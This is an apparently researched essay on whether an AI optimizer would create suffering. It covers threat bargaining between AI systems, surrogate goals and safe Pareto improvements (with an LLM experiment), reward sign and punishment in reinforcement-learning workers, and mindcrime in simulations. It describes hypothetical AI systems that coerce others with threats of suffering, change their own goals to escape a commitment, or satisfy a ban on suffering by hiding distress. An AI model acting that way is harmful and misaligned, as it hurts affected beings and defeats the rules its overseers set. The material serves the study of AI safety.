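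To get an informed suspect to talk, an interrogator would have to make two promises that he can't keep. The first is to stop once the suspect has confessed, but a suspect who reveals something useful has shown that he knows useful things, which is a reason to continue. The second is to continue for as long as the suspect stays silent, but long silence suggests that the suspect knows nothing, in which case further torture would do harm without any benefit. Consistent with this reasoning, an Al Qaeda training manual quoted in the article warns that giving a little information to avoid torture only makes the torture worse.

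The longer a suspect stays silent, the less likely he is to be informed. Suppose he is equally likely to be informed or ignorant, and an informed suspect has an even chance of talking in each round. The chance that he is informed falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent round, to 1/5 after two, and to 1/9 after three. At some point it is too low to justify another round.

Baliga and Ely prove that the number of rounds has an upper limit, which doesn't depend on how valuable the information is or how long each round lasts. If the interrogator reconsiders every hour instead of every day, the same number of rounds takes a twenty-fourth of the time, and the total threat shrinks with it. As the rounds become very short, the value of torture approaches zero.

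Most obvious remedies make things worse or don't help. A known deadline, as in the "ticking time-bomb" scenario, lowers the value of torture further. Adding a harsher method undermines the milder one, since a suspect who starts talking under sleep deprivation can expect waterboarding next. A specialist who likes torturing people would continue however long the suspect stayed silent, but he wouldn't stop after a confession. Small payments for each piece of information keep working, because the interrogator gets something every time he pays. A harmless method may therefore score higher than torture for an interrogator who can't commit, in which case a ban wouldn't lower his score.

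This result depends on an interrogator who keeps reconsidering, because shorter rounds would make no difference if he could commit fully. AI systems may be much better at committing than people, because they might be able to show each other the code that determines their decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that this kind of transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. An indifferent optimizer would also lack the moral costs that help limit torture in the model. The second commitment problem arises from doubt about whether the suspect has anything to give, whereas the system that wants the power station knows who has it. So Baliga and Ely's argument, though strong against human interrogation, is much weaker against threats between machines.

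### Mistaken beliefs and clashing commitments

The reassuring arguments assume that each side knows enough about the other. Suppose the target has resolved never to yield, but the threatener still thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. The threatener expects 47.5 points, so it makes the threat. It ends up with −5 points, and a million minds suffer. Pressure against a ban therefore depends on the threatener's estimate of the probability, which may be far from the true one. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most settings at least one side will lack perfect knowledge of how attractive different threats are.

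Commitments can also fail when both sides reason carefully. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), for the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers AI systems that lock themselves into incompatible positions. In its example, two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before discovering that the two add up to 120%.

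A system that is known to back down when demands clash invites the other to demand more, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally to its demands. For the same reason, a target may prefer to commit unconditionally to refusing. This protects the target if the threatener learns of the commitment in time. But if the threatener has already bound itself to carry out the threat, the two commitments together guarantee the suffering.

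### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Some threats will probably fail, so several researchers have looked for ways to make the failures harmless. One is a "surrogate goal", an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

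In Baumann's example, Alice wants to make money and stay alive, and she worries that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter to exist. Bob can then threaten to make one. The change doesn't protect Alice from extortion, so she may still give him money. But if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes a platinum sphere and Alice is still alive.

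In the power station case, suppose a surrogate goal makes the target care as much about the sphere as about the million minds, and the sphere also takes 5 points to make. Threatening the sphere is then worth 47.5 points, the same as threatening agony, so the threatener loses nothing under a ban on suffering, instead of 21 points. If the sphere took only 4 points to make, threatening it would be worth 48, and the threatener would choose it even without a ban. The protection comes from the design of the target, so the designers of the threatening system don't have to do anything for it to work.

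The details are hard to get right. The sphere has to be rare, or Alice will waste effort preventing spheres that nobody is using against her. She could instead care about spheres only when someone makes them as part of a threat, but then she needs a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade. Bob might also raise the stakes by threatening both to kill her and to make the sphere. To discourage this, Baumann suggests that Alice should consider larger spheres worse, without limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one instead.

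Bob also has to believe that Alice's goal has changed. Once she really hates the sphere, she has a reason to keep that quiet, because revealing her new goal invites threats against it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Among AI systems, a threatener might be able to verify the goal by simulating the target, or developers could build in the goal from the start.

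Ideally, threats against Alice would become neither more nor less attractive. If spheres are too expensive to make, Bob goes back to threatening her life. If they are too cheap, he makes more threats than before and gains resources from them. The right balance may also change, for instance if better mining makes platinum cheap.

### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, state the idea in general mathematical terms. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if nobody is worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to how a conflict plays out that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, whoever would have won.

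Their main example has two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can either demand the desert with an army or refrain and only defend existing territory. The payoffs are:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either country could also go without an army, but neither does by default because an armed neighbour would then invade. Under the proposal, both countries tell their representatives to leave the army at home. A representative can still demand the desert by sending only the country's leader. If both do this, there is no war and each country gets 1. However, each representative must treat this outcome as if it were worth −3, perhaps because the country bases the representative's pay on that value. The instructions apply only if the other country gives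 matching ones, since otherwise one side could cheat by sending its army.

The representatives now face the same game with different labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives will play it the same way and will never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. A harmless clash of leaders then replaces any war that would have happened, and every other result stays the same. Neither country needs to predict who would have won the desert.

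If the representatives play the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each makes a demand a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country gets 0.75 on average. With the new instructions, each gets 1.

Such an improvement isn't always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study players who keep their true values but can agree in advance how a symbolic game will determine their real actions. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first 8 and the second nothing. No one would normally choose this, but it creates 8 points in total, which the drivers can agree to share.

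With that option and side payments, the drivers can replace every payoff with half its old value plus 2.5. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, while 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and −9 becomes −2. The new game has the same structure, so they should play it the same way. To produce the −2, they agree on a lottery between crashing and both swerving. This makes crashes less frequent, but the lottery still ends in one five times in twelve.

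If nobody could concede, at most 6 points would be available, and the payoffs in each of the three outcomes without a crash would already total 6. The drivers couldn't raise those payoffs, and softening only the crash would make daring more attractive and change how they play. The desert agreement avoids this problem because the representatives still act as if a clash were terrible. By the same logic, a surrogate goal has to matter to the agent that faces the threat, even though it doesn't matter to anyone else.

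*Renegotiation* doesn't require either side to adopt new goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each side submits a program that makes its usual demands. If the demands clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two systems negotiating over a successor's values. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but without using the device.

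The parties may fail to reach an agreement even if it would benefit everyone. If conflict becomes less harmful, one side may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks, and the other side may then refuse to take part. The parties could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced systems to use these methods by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, since an early commitment could rule them out. An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If it sets its demands first, knowing that it won't be harmed by a failed threat, it has less reason to keep them moderate.

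### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can treat a decoy threat as seriously as a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user, for example by threatening to spend $100 on advertisements against the user's business. In a matching version, the person threatens to burn $100 instead. They wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the first.

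Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on its own responses to ordinary threats worked best, and a three-step method worked nearly as well. In that method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites the message as an ordinary threat in a separate session, and responds to the rewritten version in a third. The separation matters because a model that knew nobody would be hurt might be more willing to refuse.

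The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money without threatening anyone. The three-step method changed choices by at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model, while training changed them by about 9%. A plain prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often.

These were older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could only give in or refuse. GPT-3.5 often declined to rewrite the threats, so the three-step method has results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiment also did not include a threatener that chooses what to threaten. It provides some evidence that designers can build the response a surrogate goal needs, but not that threateners would believe in it or switch to the decoy.

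### Whether the decoy would last

Yudkowsky independently suggested a similar decoy in his article on hyperexistential risk, partly to guard against an objective with a flipped sign, and then rejected it. The system would regard a piece of paper with a particular code on it as the worst thing in the world. But a capable system would notice that anyone who might produce the paper would do so only because its own objective penalizes it. The system could therefore prevent the paper from being produced by building a successor that doesn't care about it. Agents making threats would then go back to their original targets.

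Baumann accepts that the modified agent has this incentive, and adds that it might also protect the sphere with a second decoy. He thinks the agent could solve the problem by committing to its new goals, for instance by valuing them for their own sake, but admits that it isn't clear how to build in such a commitment. Blocking all goal changes could cause trouble if the agent later had a good reason to change. He also argues that an agent using updateless decision theory, which chooses a complete policy in advance instead of deciding case by case, wouldn't have to change its goals at all. It would take threats against the sphere seriously because that is part of the best policy. The disagreement depends on whether an agent can commit itself, and a threatener needs the same ability to make its threats credible.

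Surrogate goals are meant for agents that already have something to lose. Sotala and Gloor warn against creating such agents carelessly. They consider giving AI systems a simple fallback goal in case the main objective fails. Reducing suffering would be a risky choice, though it may seem an obvious one, because if there are several powerful systems, the others could create large amounts of suffering to coerce the one that wants to reduce it.

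A ban on *creating* suffering is less vulnerable to this coercion, depending on how it assigns responsibility. If the ban covers only suffering that the system itself causes, another system gains nothing by threatening to hurt someone, because refusing doesn't break the rule. If it covers all the suffering that follows from a plan, the system would have to give in to every real threat, because refusing to hand over the power station would violate the ban.

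## Pain as a way to motivate subagents

Running the power station is a large job, so the optimizer that ends up with it would probably build subagents, such as repair robots and planning software. These subagents would have to notice damage, give up on methods that fail and keep going at dull tasks. Animals manage this partly because failing hurts. If pain were also the best way to get this behaviour from subagents, a ban on suffering would lower the output of every subagent the optimizer built.

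Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has discussed this possibility at length. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* defines suffering subroutines as sub-agents within larger structures that might be seen as suffering to varying degrees. (In programming, a subroutine is a piece of code that does one job.) People mostly use "suffering subroutines" for components too simple to speak up for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that present-day systems for news reporting or automated stock trading might count as slightly conscious. Most people would reject that, but the argument about workers requires only that some future worker be complex enough to suffer and more useful because it does.

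### The argument from evolution

Sotala and Gloor note that pain, or something like it, occurs in a wide variety of animals. They cite a US National Research Council committee, which held that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and since it evolved, it might be the simplest way to do this. A superintelligence could therefore build workers that feel pain if this was the most efficient way to make them useful. Baumann similarly suggests that learning might be more efficient with negative signals as well as positive ones.

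Sotala and Gloor give another reason to expect such workers to have more bad feelings than good ones. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's proposal that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as when fear creates an urge to escape, while positive emotions encourage broad activities such as play, which build skills, friendships and other resources over time. An optimizer in full control of its workers would have a use for the specific responses. It might have little use for workers that accumulate friends and possessions of their own, so the workers could feel plenty of fear and almost no joy.

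How much the argument proves depends on why pain evolved. The neuroscientist Ben Seymour holds in *Pain* that pain's core function is to direct behaviour away from harm, in both the short and the long term. Any worker that can be damaged needs something with that function. But Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* also gives reasons for pain that have more to do with bodies than with the task. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng claims that emotions use energy, so an animal should have them sparingly. For example, making fire painful takes less energy than making everything except fire pleasant.

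Nerve cells also can't fire at a negative rate. If one set of cells signalled both good and bad events, it would have to fire fairly fast all the time so that its rate could fall as well as rise. Two sets, one for each kind of event, can stay nearly silent on an ordinary day. But a computer stores −8 in the same space as +5, and it uses that space at every step, whether or not anything important has happened. So part of the explanation for separate pain systems in animals doesn't apply to software, and an optimizer that can design workers from scratch has options that evolution lacked.

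A year before the joint paper, Gloor himself wrote that it was unclear whether robot workers would perform best if they occasionally suffered. He warned that an indifferent system would create suffering minds for the slightest benefit, but he left open whether there would be any benefit.

### Whether unhappy minds work harder

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which most minds are uploads, human brains copied into software, and work constantly. Sotala and Gloor report that he warned in 2014 that nobody can be sure happy minds are the most productive under all conditions, and that anxious or unhappy ones might do better. He observes that people seldom put forth full effort and that it is sometimes painful when they do. He asks the reader to imagine running up a steep treadmill with no break until they die more than 49 years later.

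The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2016 book describes such a world, expects the uploads to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that this relies on economic pressure and well-being happening to coincide. Bostrom's scenario would also need a coincidence, because the most productive mood would have to be unpleasant, but he claims only that the scenario can't be ruled out.

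Both scenarios begin with copies of human brains, which already contain the mechanisms for pain. An optimizer that builds workers from scratch has a much wider choice than an employer of uploads, who chooses among human moods, so even a firm answer about uploads would settle only part of the question.

Animal experiments offer some evidence about punishment, as opposed to mood. The Reducing Suffering article quotes a review of studies going back to 1912, in which rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. Early studies of people making simple two-way choices also found that negative feedback worked better. Several researchers thought this was because it gave more information. Suppose a learner picks one of two doors on a hunch. Being told "wrong" shows that the hunch was mistaken and the other door was correct, while being told "right" doesn't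 confirm the hunch, because the learner may have been lucky. With more than two options, "wrong" no longer identifies the correct answer, and a study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback.

If that explanation is correct, the advantage came from the information the punishment gave the learner, and an unfelt signal with the same information would work as well. The article also mentions a finding that bees learn faster when they are punished for wrong choices as well as rewarded for correct ones. This finding may have the same explanation, because the punished bees receive two kinds of signal instead of one. A dog trainer quoted in the article admits that purely positive methods can be slower.

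### Adding a constant to every reward

In reinforcement learning, punishment is usually just a negative number, so designers might hope to remove it by adding a large enough constant to every reward. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) shows when this leaves an agent's best behaviour unchanged.

Take a task that never ends, and an agent with a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, so that a point one step away is worth 0.9 of a point now. The agent maximizes its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards:

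*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

If a designer adds a constant *c* to every reward, the return becomes

*G*′ = *G* + *c*(1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …) = *G* + *c*/(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.9 and *c* = 10, the extra amount is 10/0.1 = 100, whatever the agent does. Suppose a careful policy loses 1 point a step and a careless one loses 3, for returns of −10 and −30. After the change, they earn 9 and 7 points a step, for returns of 90 and 70. The careful policy still leads by 20 points, but the agent now receives only rewards instead of only punishments.

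Tomasik's own proof concerns an agent with a fixed life of *T* steps and no discounting, where adding *c* to every reward raises every policy's total by *Tc*. He notes a rare exception when the environment reacts to the reward numbers themselves. If a robot prints its last reward and a roboticist smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones, the shift changes what happens to the robot.

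A more common exception is a task that can end early. Suppose a worker loses 1 point for every step it spends in a burning building, with an exit five steps away. Leaving gives a return of about −4.1 and staying forever gives −10, so it leaves. If the designer adds 10 points to each step inside, leaving gives about 36.9 and staying gives 90, so the worker stays in the fire. To restore the original behaviour, the designer must also give the worker 10 points a step after it gets out, which raises the return from leaving to about 95.9.

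Whether rewards are positive or negative matters if a worker can destroy itself. Tomasik points out that an agent with only negative rewards would try to end its life as soon as possible if it assigned death a value of zero, while one with only positive rewards would try to live as long as it could. An optimizer could therefore have a reason to prefer positive rewards if it wants durable workers, and negative rewards if it wants workers to finish a job and shut down. In either case, it could get the same result by changing the value that workers assign to death.

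### Learning under a shifted reward

The proof is about the best policy, but an agent still has to find that policy. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) points out that two reward functions can define the same optimal policy, yet an agent may solve the task efficiently with one and get stuck in worse behaviour with the other.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which action a worker learns to take. For example, suppose a worker repeatedly pulls one of two levers, always choosing the one with the higher estimated reward. Its estimate for each lever starts at zero and then becomes the average reward that lever has given. The first lever gives −3 and the second gives −1. The worker tries the first, finds it worse than zero, then tries the second and settles on it, which is the better choice. If we add 10 to each reward, the first lever gives 7. This is higher than the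 worker's estimate of zero for the second lever, so it keeps pulling the first and never discovers that the second gives 9.

The worker explores here because of the gap between the rewards and its starting estimates, not because of the punishment itself. If the designer also raises those estimates to 10, the reward falls 7 short of the estimate, so the worker tries the other lever and ends up with 9. In the endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates have to rise by 100. A standard learner that keeps its estimates in a table then makes exactly the same choices at every step as it did under the negative rewards. Large neural networks are more sensitive to the scale of the numbers they learn from, so the match may be less exact for them.

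A ban only on negative rewards would therefore have almost no effect on an optimizer's performance in tasks of this kind. But the worker with shifted rewards makes the same comparisons as before, is disappointed at the same moments, and avoids the same things. If the original worker suffered, it is hard to see why the new one wouldn't.

### What the sign of a reward leaves open

Tomasik considers it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on minus signs in an algorithm, particularly since computer hardware represents negative numbers as strings of zeros and ones, like any other number. He considers several other places to draw the boundary.

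One way to distinguish pain from pleasure is by whether the agent would rather have the experience than nothing. This fits agents that can choose to end their lives. But Tomasik says he would still feel pain and pleasure as distinct if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and a simple learning agent has no concept of death.

Another possibility is that pain is tied to avoiding things and pleasure to seeking them, but many tasks can be described either way. In a standard exercise, an agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of −1 when the pole falls. The agent could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

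The Reducing Suffering article suggests a boundary between states that are good enough and states that call for a change, like the choice between re-electing a politician and forcing her out. On this view, a person can be content without being in the best possible state. A simple learning agent is never content in this sense, because it treats the step from 0 to 1 as just as worthwhile as the step from −1 to 0. A stricter version, which the article links to Buddhism's Second Noble Truth, counts any craving to change one's state as suffering. The good-enough account doesn't easily explain a dental cleaning, where the patient sits still and follows the default course despite being in discomfort. A possible answer is that the patient still wishes the pain would stop but suppresses the wish.

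These accounts have very different consequences for a ban. If suffering is a persistent craving for something better, a worker that always looks for improvements suffers by its nature, and the optimizer would have to replace it with one that stops at "good enough". This would reduce output in any job where more effort keeps improving the result. If suffering requires something narrower, such as the kind of self-model that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes, many capable workers may lack it already. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, calls his account a first, rudimentary working concept. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) describes its attempt at a general theory as very preliminary.

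Tomasik thinks that applying the words "pleasure" and "pain" to a simple learning agent is like applying "chair" and "table" to a boulder on a beach. Someone could use the boulder as either, but neither word fits it well. This view would give little guidance to a designer who wanted to comply with a ban on suffering.

### Learning from punishment separately

If the worker's design treats bad outcomes differently from good ones, adding a constant can change its behaviour. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, asked whether such a design has any computational advantage apart from avoiding the brain's difficulty with negative quantities. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns what to do and what not to do in parallel, then combines the two.

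Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, explain the mechanism and develop it further. The system first splits each reward *r* into a positive part and a negative part:

*r*⁺ = max(*r*, 0) and *r*⁻ = min(*r*, 0).

When MaxPain estimates an action's value, it assumes the best possible choice at the next step for the positive part of the reward and the worst for the negative part. Suppose a robot is about to enter a narrow passage where it could drive on safely or hit a wall and lose 1 point. An ordinary learner assumes that the robot will drive on, so it doesn't lower the value of entering. MaxPain's punishment estimate assumes the collision and, with a discount factor of 0.9, lowers the value of entering by 0.9. This pushes the robot to avoid places where harm is possible, as well as the harm itself.

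If an engineer added 10 to every reward before the split, no reward would be negative any longer, the punishment estimate would be zero everywhere, and the robot would lose its caution. So in some designs, the sign of a reward affects behaviour. The engineer could still add a constant to the punishment part after the split, which would make its numbers positive without changing the robot's behaviour.

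Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain on a grid and on a delayed version of "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They report substantially better early exploration and learning, with much safer behaviour. Wang and Uchibe show how reward and penalty teach different behaviours in a 9-by-9 maze. An agent that received only a reward of 1 for reaching the goal learned to take shortcuts, while one that received only a penalty of 0.1 for each collision learned to treat the areas around obstacles as dangerous and move cautiously.

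They then trained a simulated wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner in three larger mazes. It earned 5 points at the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. They compared four methods, with five runs of each:

| Method | Separate punishment estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, a standard method | No | Longest routes and most collisions |
| SQL, which averages over actions | No | Far fewer collisions, but cautious driving and long routes |
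| softDMP, a successor to MaxPain | Yes | Early drop in collisions and efficient routes, but erratic safety in the hardest maze |
| klDMP, the new method | Yes | Slower start, then competitive routes and steadier safety |

In softDMP, the two halves learn separately, and the robot combines them only when it chooses an action. In klDMP, each half also shapes what the other learns. This shared learning helped only after some adjustment. In the small maze, the goal-seeking half favored some actions too strongly early on, which kept the robot from learning what it should have from collisions until the researchers blended that half's influence with random choice.

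The experiment measures what a robot gains from tracking punishment separately, not what it gains from punishment itself, because all four methods received the same penalty for collisions. The comparison somewhat favours klDMP, because Wang and Uchibe searched for its best settings in this study but took the settings for SQL and softDMP from earlier work. SQL also eliminated many of the collisions without tracking punishment separately, but it took longer routes.

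Other results are mixed. *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) compared MaxPain with a different two-part method and found that MaxPain performed poorly at playing a game. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on combining several value estimates, identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency.

*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) comes closer to comparing agents with and without "pain". Its simulated agents search a grid for food. In one version, the food stays in place for the agent's 2,500-step lifetime. In another, it moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step lifetime. The researchers searched for the best settings for each type of agent and scored each type by total reward. Agents with a model of normal or chronic pain generally did better than agents with none.

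Even this supports only the claim that an extra signal about how things are going is useful. In all of these studies, "pain" is the name of a quantity in a program, and the researchers could have called it a damage report. None of the experiments tests whether a worker feels the signal, or whether feeling it would help the worker use it better.

### Gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce has proposed that minds could do without suffering. In his vision, as Tomasik describes it, experiences of varying intensity motivate an agent, but all of them are good. Reducing Suffering calls these experiences "gradients of bliss". Damage would feel less wonderful than health, so the agent would still have a reason to avoid it.

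The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert shows how hard it is to build such an agent using only pleasure. A robot that got considerable pleasure from looking after an injured leg would probably try to get injured so that it could enjoy the treatment. If it got pleasure from narrowly escaping injury, it would seek out danger. If it were happier the safer it felt, it might neglect an accidental injury.

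A gradient can avoid these mistakes if the designer chooses the right levels. The robot could earn 10 points a step when healthy, 5 when injured and caring for the leg, and 2 when injured and neglecting it. All three rewards are positive, yet the robot has no reason to get injured, because 5 is less than 10, and good reason to treat an injury, because 5 is more than 2. Schubert anticipates this too, and objects that if shifting all the feelings upward doesn't change behaviour, an injured robot would still yell for help, "so it seems that the pain would not have been banished after all".

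Tomasik agrees because he is a functionalist, meaning he thinks mental states depend on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, relabelling the numbers doesn't change the experience. The designer can remove the suffering only by changing how the worker functions, which might reduce its output. Someone who thinks experience depends on something other than function could accept that two workers might behave identically with only one of them in pain. The suffering would then be a by-product, and the optimizer would lose nothing by obeying the ban, though nobody could tell from the workers' behaviour which of them complied.

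Still, different motivations can produce much the same work. A teacher who wants good results in mathematics can make the lessons entertaining or threaten to fail anyone who doesn't study. People also differ in their hedonic set point, the level of mood they tend to return to, and those with quite different set points can usually hold down jobs. The Reducing Suffering article suggests that minds can therefore have similar abilities but different underlying feelings. This is probably the best evidence for Pearce's proposal, because people with high set points already exist and function well. But it shows only that contented and miserable workers can both be competent, and an optimizer that takes the maximum would act on even a small difference in their performance. People with high set points also still feel severe pain when they break a leg.

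Tomasik doubts that a functioning civilization could eliminate pain entirely. He guesses that it will always need some systems whose responses to bad news closely resemble those of an animal in pain. He thinks pain could in principle be reduced dramatically, but that our robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to do it.

### What a worker without suffering would cost

The shadow price of a ban on suffering workers depends first on the difference in output between the best worker that can suffer and the best one that can't. If the first repairs 100 turbines a year and the second repairs 98, an optimizer under a total ban loses two repairs a year for every worker, and it loses none if the second also repairs 100. The experiments on punishment don't measure this difference, because none of them compares a worker that suffers with one that doesn't.

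Gloor describes a system that might accept such a loss. Its goal is to create happy simulated minds, but it also cooperates with people who want less suffering. Depending on how much less efficient "suffering-proof" algorithms turn out to be, he thinks it might prevent most of the suffering in its workers and other tools while giving up no more than, say, 15% of the happy minds.

Finding the harmless design also takes time. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that follows classical utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. By one of Bostrom's estimates, every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally would count an hour of research into suffering-free robots as a loss of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ lives. If robots that suffer were ready first, it might well launch them, even though it counts suffering as bad. But that loss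 occurs only once. After somebody finds a harmless design that works as well, every later worker can use it without further delay, and this source of pressure disappears.

Even if a ban reduces output very little, it is useful only if the optimizer switches to a harmless design. The optimizer can satisfy a rule against negative rewards without losing any output by adding a constant to every reward, but if Tomasik is right, this prevents no suffering. A rule against distress in workers could lead to a worker whose distress doesn't show. If this worker repairs 99 turbines and the harmless one repairs 98, the optimizer chooses the first, just as it chose plan B over plan C.

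A rule might also test for suffering at the wrong level. In one thought experiment, the citizens of China use telephones to imitate the cells of a single brain. Tomasik observes that the brain could be happy while all the citizens are miserable. Likewise, a worker could be content overall while some of its modules suffer. His example is a system in which several components each push for a different action and only one wins, though he isn't sure whether the others would mind.

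A ban that limited suffering per mind might not reduce the total, because an optimizer could replace one large worker with many small ones that each stayed below the limit. Tomasik thinks that sentience comes in degrees and that today's learning agents have a very small but nonzero amount. He guesses, using a number he admits he made up, that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than such an agent per learning update. But computers run updates thousands of times faster, so the algorithms on a graduate student's laptop may matter about as much as one insect.

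Tomasik proposes adapting the "three Rs" of animal research (replace, reduce and refine) to learning agents. For video games, he suggests training the characters in advance and having them use what they learned without learning more during play. An optimizer could do the same with its workers. If workers suffer only while learning from their mistakes, training one and copying it a million times would limit the suffering to that one. Copying also takes less computation than training a million workers separately, so an optimizer might choose it even without a ban. However, the copies would be worse at handling surprises, so in a job with many surprises the optimizer would gain from letting them keep learning.

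An optimizer also gives up more by obeying the ban if suffering is defined more broadly. A ban on human-like agony may rule out only a few designs, most of which have good substitutes. If the ban covers the frustrated goals of every simple process, Tomasik sees no way to comply "unless you dispense with computation altogether". Obeying would then prevent an optimizer from achieving nearly everything it otherwise could, so it would gain from almost any gap in the rule.

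## Simulated minds and the demand for accurate prediction

An optimizer could create suffering minds just by predicting people's behavior in enough detail, even if it never built any workers. Bostrom calls this mindcrime. Arbital's *Mindcrime* defines it as moral harm within an AI's own cognitive processes, for example if the AI contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. Most other alignment problems concern what a system does to the outside world, but mindcrime could happen inside a system that hurts nobody outside it and whose owners see only good forecasts.

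Some of these minds might be working parts of the system, such as a program that allocates memory and is reflective enough to be conscious. According to Arbital, this could be a less severe problem, because the most efficient parts wouldn't obviously need a capacity for pleasure and pain. Models of people are more worrying because people do have that capacity, and an accurate model has to account for it.

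### From a rough model to a person

A rough model of an aeroplane might contain only its shape, its mass and the power of its engines. Engineers need a model that also simulates the air flowing over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. Arbital argues that as the predictions become finer, the computation looks more like a detailed simulation of the aeroplane in flight. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky finds the same pattern in astronomy. Early models used cycles and epicycles and didn't much resemble the Solar System. Later ones tracked a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, accurately enough for astronomers to deduce Neptune's existence from the remaining errors.

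Extending the argument from aeroplanes to people requires assuming functionalism. A simulated aeroplane can't carry passengers, but if functionalism is right, a simulation that works like a mind has a mind.

To predict a man called Fred, an AI needs a model that reproduces what he says, including his answer when somebody asks whether he is conscious. Yudkowsky expects that a sufficiently detailed model of himself would claim to have subjective experiences "for much the same reason I do". A model of Fred needn't be the same person as him, or even human, to matter morally.

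If Fred may be unhappy, the AI might run thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him and erase each one that new evidence rules out. Arbital treats erasing a conscious program as murder. A ban on suffering would cover the unhappiness but not a painless erasure.

A system could model more minds than there are people, because it can form many hypotheses about each person. A thousand hypotheses about each of seven billion people would make seven trillion models. Ordinary tasks can also require modeling minds. To follow the instructions for a toaster oven, a system may have to infer what the writer meant.

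### Experiments, evolution and alien civilizations

An AI might also simulate minds to learn about minds in general. Sotala and Gloor describe Bostrom's example of an AI that creates conscious simulated humans, puts them in various situations to study psychology and sociology, and then destroys them. They add that an AI could replay the evolution of life on Earth to gather scientific information or to estimate the location of the "Great Filter", whatever usually prevents lifeless matter from producing a civilization that others could observe. A detailed replay could repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout that history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists such simulations among the possible incidental s-risks.

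Arbital suggests three reasons an AI might model alien civilizations. It may think there could be aliens near Earth. It may suspect that it is in a simulation and want to know who is running it. Or it may follow a decision theory that considers copies of itself inside alien simulations. Yudkowsky would let only extremely safe systems think about distant civilizations in much detail, partly because a model of one might contain a hostile superintelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, mentions two other purposes, to make threats and to leave outside observers unsure whether they are simulated themselves.

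People may want such simulations too. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) suggests simulating many variations of the 21st century to see how often nuclear war breaks out, or whole populations to learn how moral views spread. The Sentience Institute, which published the report, also lists research on why humanity seems to be alone in the universe as a use for simulations.

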